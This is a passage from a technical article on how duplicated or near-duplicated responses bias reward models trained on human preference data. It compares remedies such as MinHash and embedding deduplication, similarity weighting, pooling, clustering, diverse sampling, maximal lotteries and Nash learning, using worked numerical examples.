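Weights can also be chosen for a target other than prediction loss. When Driss and colleagues chose weights to make the reward model rank chatbots as users did, the rank correlation with the users' order rose from 0.541 to 0.625. Over nine other splits that held out different chatbots, the median correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

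In another version, a simple function computes each comparison's weight from embeddings of the prompt and both responses, using the same embedding model as the Paris study. Driss and colleagues learned this function with the small model, then applied it unchanged to models of up to seven billion parameters and to comparisons that were not used to learn it. It improved on equal weights in each case.

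This function computes each comparison's weight from that comparison alone, so it can't correct for copies. A hundred copies of a comparison each get the original's weight and together count a hundred times. Relearning a separate weight for every comparison could reduce the copies' influence, but only if they raise the loss on the target set. The method reduced the weight of comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, which suggests that it could limit deliberate cloning with misleading labels. Driss and colleagues did not test the effect of adding copies with honest labels.

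## Would removing duplicates or changing the voting rule do instead?

Similarity weights leave every copy in the dataset and reduce how much each one counts. A developer could instead delete the copies before fitting the rewards, avoid collecting them, or combine the annotators' choices with a rule that copies affect less. Developers already routinely delete duplicates from language models' pretraining text, so the software exists.

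### How deduplication works

The simplest way to remove duplicates is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each text and keep only one text per hash. This misses a copy in which one word has changed.

MinHash finds texts that share much of their wording. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words, gives every sequence a pseudo-random number and records the minimum. Two texts have the same minimum with probability s, the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses five-word sequences and records 112 such minimums for each text, in 14 groups of eight. Two texts match if all eight minimums agree in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or 92% at s = 0.8 and 5% at s = 0.5.

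These settings work better for long documents than for short answers. Replacing one word in the middle of a 200-word answer leaves s at 0.95, so MinHash almost certainly finds the copy. In a 20-word answer, the same change lowers s to 0.52, and the chance of a match is about 8%. MinHash can also match texts that aren't copies. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, doesn't use MinHash because prompts built on one template can share most of their words and still differ in meaning.

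Embedding-based removal compares meanings instead. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that embeds every item, sorts the embeddings into clusters with k-means, and computes all cosine similarities within each cluster. It groups items above a similarity threshold as duplicates and keeps only the one least similar to the cluster's centre. Comparing items only within clusters saves computation but misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. When Abbas and colleagues removed half of a collection of 440 million captioned images, a model trained on the rest lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on a standard test. NVIDIA now includes the method in its data-curation software.

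That experiment measured training efficiency, for which an imprecise threshold is good enough. Reward learning is more sensitive to the threshold, and the thresholds in use vary widely. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as an example of the usual fixed cut-off, *Fine-T2I* uses 0.8, and *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses 0.70 on its prompts. With the embedding model of Schaeffer and colleagues, a threshold of 0.70 on responses would merge about half of the pairs that express different ideas.

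### What developers remove from preference data

Published pipelines for preference data mostly remove repeated comparisons or repeated prompts, not repeated responses. The pipeline for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, drops a comparison only if the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response all match those of another. It would keep a hundred paraphrases of one answer, as well as a hundred comparisons of the same answer with different responses. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that applies the same exact matching to preference pairs, with optional MinHash and embedding filters.

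Removing exact duplicates can do harm when several annotators judge the same pair. If 64 of 100 annotators prefer a to b, the data contain 64 identical records in one direction and 36 in the other. Deduplication leaves one of each, a tie. In the a, b, c population, every pair would be tied, and the fit would give all three responses the same reward. Most datasets avoid this problem because they have one label per pair. But the Community Alignment dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated, and deduplication would erase the vote counts wherever those people judged the same responses.

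Prompt deduplication mainly keeps test data separate from training data. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) pools several public preference datasets and excludes 2,245 of 24,806 held-out comparisons because their prompts also occur elsewhere in the data. Similarity weights don't replace this step. *SEDD* (2025) notes that near-duplicates shared between training and test sets make a model look better than it is.

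### Deleting labels or pooling them

Deleting a response after annotation also deletes its labels. Of the 617 metaphors for time, 85% use a river. If annotators compared the metaphors in random pairs, about 79 of the 308 pairs would contain one river metaphor, and about 7 would contain none. If a developer then treated all river metaphors as duplicates and kept just one, only 7 or 8 comparisons would remain. Pooling, which treats the river metaphors as one response and combines their labels, would keep all 86 informative comparisons.

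The choice between pooling duplicates and removing them also matters for a single pair of answers. If annotators compared each of 25 wordings of c with a once, pooling the labels gives a win rate with a standard error of at most 0.1, while keeping only one wording leaves one label and a standard error of up to 0.5.

However, deleting duplicates has a lasting effect in large networks, while the effect of importance weights can fade, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. A developer can also delete copies and record how many there were. *FineWeb2* does this for web documents and later repeats some of them according to how many copies they had, which improved the trained models. For preference data, such a record would let a developer decide separately whether common answers should count for more.

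### Can preprocessing make the standard fit robust?

For exact clones, it can. Procaccia and colleagues point out that pooling the data of all responses with the same embedding makes the standard MLE immune to exact copies. They add that no preprocessing can make it robust to near-clones, because the definition must hold for every tolerance δ. They give no further proof, and whether the remark is true depends on the kind of preprocessing and on the version of the definition. (The examples and arguments here do not come from the published papers.)

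Pooling everything within a fixed radius fails because adding a copy can still change the ranking. Suppose x and z are close enough to merge, and a beats x 44% of the time and z 58% of the time. With equal numbers of labels, a beats the merged group 51% of the time and ranks above it. If someone adds an exact copy of x with its own labels, a's win rate against the group falls to (44 + 44 + 58)/3, or about 49%, and a ranks below it. Merging exact copies first doesn't help, because a copy that differs very slightly from x has almost the same effect.

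Keeping one fixed representative works better. Consider this procedure, with a merging radius ρ:

1. Go through the responses in the order in which they joined the dataset.
2. Keep each response that is at least ρ away from every response already kept.
3. Fit the standard MLE to the kept responses.
4. Score each dropped response from its own win rates against the kept ones, using the first-order condition.

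Suppose a near-clone of x is added at the end of the list. If the procedure kept x, it drops the clone for being too close to x. If it dropped x, then x was less than ρ from some kept response, and so is the clone once ε is small enough. Either way, the kept set and all existing rewards do not change. The clone has nearly the same win rates as x, so it gets nearly the same reward. The procedure therefore satisfies the 2025 definition, in which ε may depend on M, and this contradicts the remark.

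But the rewards jump when a response crosses the merging radius. Let ρ be 0.1, and place two versions of c on a line from it, c₁ at distance 0.099 and c₂ at 0.101. Annotators judge both exactly as they judge c, and a and b are far away. With a negligible penalty, the rewards are:

| Candidates | Kept responses | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, c₁ | a, b, c | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
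| a, b, c, c₁, c₂ | a, b, c, c₂ | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.09 |

Adding c₂ puts b in first place, even though c₂ is only 0.002 from c₁. The 2025 definition allows this because ε can be 0.001 for this M. The procedure fails the version in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which requires one ε for every M, because c₁ can lie as close to the radius as we like. Under Voronoi weights, with a, b and c at their usual corners of the unit square, adding c₂ would change the group weight of c by only about 0.001.

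*CuraWeb* softens the threshold with a weighted vote on pairs whose similarity is between 0.90 and 1.00. If the vote ends in either keeping or deleting each text, a small change can still switch a text from kept to deleted. Removing this jump entirely requires reducing a response's influence gradually, as similarity weights do.

### Clusters as candidates

Clustering addresses a different problem, the shortage of labels. The Paris dataset has 1,000 comparisons among about 2,000 responses, which could form about two million pairs. If a developer groups the responses into 20 equal clusters, each of the 190 pairs of clusters has about five comparisons, and the standard error of a win rate is up to 0.22. With three clusters, each pair has about 222 comparisons and the standard error is at most 0.034, but the fit can no longer distinguish answers within a topic.

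Procaccia and colleagues suggest using such clusters as "meta-alternatives" before computing weights. Simple averaging inside a cluster would have the same problem as pooling, because adding copies of one member shifts the cluster's win rate. A developer can avoid this by computing the weights for individual responses first, then fitting the weighted MLE with one shared reward per cluster. Each cluster's weight is then the sum of its members' weights, and its win rate against another cluster is an average over pairs of members, weighted by w(x)w(y).

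Suppose x and z in the example have equal weights. An exact copy of x takes half of x's weight, so a still beats the cluster 51% of the time. This works only if the copy joins x's cluster and the other clusters stay the same. If adding the copy makes the algorithm redraw the clusters, rewards can jump as they do at a merging radius.

### Diverse responses before labelling

Removing duplicates before annotators see them wastes no labels. Zhang and colleagues go further with negatively correlated sampling, in which they ask the model for different responses. If every set of four metaphors for time contained one river, rivers would make up 25% of the responses instead of 85%.

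When the responses already exist, a developer can select a varied subset. *CommunityBench* (2026) does this with Reddit comments, using *maximal marginal relevance*, which repeatedly picks the comment that is close to the request but far from those already picked. It then builds sets of options from comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any comment with a similarity of 0.8 or more to one already in the set.

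Diverse sampling also gives rare answers more labels, whereas weighting only makes their few existing labels count for more. But diverse sampling doesn't guarantee that the dataset will stay balanced as data is added. If somebody merges it with another dataset that is full of rivers, the imbalance returns. Diverse sampling also doesn't help the many datasets that are already labeled.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

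The remedies so far keep a reward for each response and change the data. *Maximal lotteries*, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965, change the voting rule. The outcome is a probability distribution over responses, chosen so that no other distribution beats it on average. Write g(x, y) = p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x) for the margin of x over y. A distribution q is a maximal lottery if

Σ q(x) g(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y

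with the sum over all x in M. If one response beats every other by majority, it gets probability 1.

In the a, b, c population, no response beats both of the others. Response a beats b by 0.279, b beats c by 0.279, and c beats a by 0.099. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a and c get 0.425 each and b gets 0.15. Adding an exact copy of c changes none of these margins, so a and b keep their probabilities and the two versions of c share 0.425 in any proportion.

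Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can change the lottery however close they are. Suppose, in an example not from the survey, that annotators judge c′ against a and b exactly as they judge c, but 50.1% prefer c′ to c. The only maximal lottery now gives c′ the whole 0.425 and c nothing, and the same happens at 50.001%.

This change hardly affects users, who see one version of the answer instead of another. The total probability of c and c′ matters more, and it is stable whenever the original lottery is unique. As the clone's win rates approach those of c, the lottery can only approach one that would be maximal if the clone were exact, and all such lotteries give c and c′ the same total probability.

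But how close the clone must be depends on M. If 50.1% of annotators prefer a to c, a gets probability 1. Suppose a version c′ is then added that 50.1% prefer to a and 50.1% prefer to c. Now c′ gets probability 1 and a drops to 0, although the win rate of c′ against a is only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of c. Fitted rewards for the three would all be within 0.01 of one another.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the idea to language models. It trains a model to write responses that annotators prefer to those of any competing model, using a learned model of pairwise preferences instead of a reward. In practice it also penalizes departures from the base model, and this penalty changes how clones behave. With penalty strength τ, the trained model's probability for a response y is proportional to

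(base probability of y) · exp(P(y) / τ)

where P(y) is the chance that y beats a response from the trained model itself. Small differences in win rates now have only small effects, so c′ no longer displaces c completely. But invariance to exact copies is gone if the copies add to the base model's probability for an answer. With τ = 0.1 and a base model that gives a, b and c equal chances, the trained model gives a 44% and c 29%. If the base model is equally likely to write a, b, c or a copy of c, a falls to 31%, and c and its copy together rise to 40%.

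Halpern and colleagues report another reason to use maximal lotteries, unrelated to clones. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and annotators multiply them by a large η before choosing, the best achievable mean reward is at most about η/2 times the lottery's mean reward. No rule can guarantee a smaller factor from one comparison per annotator. Choosing the response with the highest average win rate instead gives a worst-case factor of at least about η.

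### Choices among more than two responses

Duplicates cause a different failure when annotators pick the best of several responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) traces it to the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Suppose half of a population prefers dogs to cats. If the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog". The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to several options, with equal rewards for all three, predicts that only a third will.

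Fitting that model to real choices therefore penalizes answers with duplicates. If 60% of annotators want one kind of answer and see two versions of it, each version gets 30% of the choices and the minority's answer gets 40%. The fit then gives the minority's answer a reward ln(4/3) higher than that of either version. Xu and colleagues derive how large a majority must be to avoid this when a language model samples the options. If the language model writes the majority's kind of answer 80% of the time, any majority is enough with two options, but with four the majority must exceed 66%.

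The example has only two kinds of answer, so adding copies cannot reverse their order under pairwise comparisons. The majority's answer does better than the minority's against every opponent of either kind, however many copies there are. The failure that Procaccia and colleagues prove for pairwise comparisons requires a third kind of answer.

Xu and colleagues also tested reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated annotators who chose GPT-4's fuller answers about 70% of the time and GPT-3.5's shorter ones otherwise. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer replaced the pairs, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model favoured GPT-3.5. The experiment used only one question and simulated annotators, but the result fits the arithmetic, because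 splitting 70% among three GPT-4 answers gives each about 23%, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

Converting these choices into pairs doesn't solve the problem. If the chosen response counts as beating the other three, each choice of GPT-3.5 produces three wins over GPT-4, while each choice of GPT-4 produces only one over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then appears to win 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of its comparisons with GPT-4. Full rankings of the four answers would give the correct 30%.

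Two other methods fail even on pairs, because they use a response's log-probability under the language model as its reward. In an example by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer the first of two kinds of answer, and that kind has ten possible wordings. The trained model gives the first kind 60% of the time if the second kind also has ten wordings, but only 13% of the time if the second has 100. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so these methods should favour them.

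Xu and colleagues leave remedies to future work. For choices among several options, one possible remedy based on similarity weights is to multiply each option's exp(r) by that option's share of its group. With a share of 1/3 for each GPT-4 answer, the fit recovers the correct odds of 70 to 30.

### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
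| Deleting repeated comparisons | Text matching | Nothing for reworded copies or copies with new opponents | Vote counts, if several people judged the same pair |
| Pooling exact copies | Identical embeddings | Exact copies change nothing | Nothing |
| Pooling within a radius | Embedding, radius | Nothing when a group contains distinct responses | Differences within groups |
| Keeping a fixed representative | Embedding, radius, fixed order | Close enough clones change no old reward, but "close enough" depends on M | Most labels of dropped responses |
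| Clusters with similarity weights inside | Embedding, clusters, reference space S | Near-clones change little while the clusters stay the same | Ranking within clusters |
| Diverse sampling | New responses and new labels | Nothing formal | Information about how common each answer is |
| Weighted MLE | Embedding, S, a representative dataset | Near-clones change little, with one distance for every M | Effective sample size |
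| Maximal lottery | Win rates for every pair | Exact copies leave group totals unchanged; near-clones change them little if the lottery is unique and they are close enough for M | A score for each response |
| Nash learning with a penalty | Model of pairwise preferences | Nothing if copies add to the base model's probability for an answer | A score for each response |
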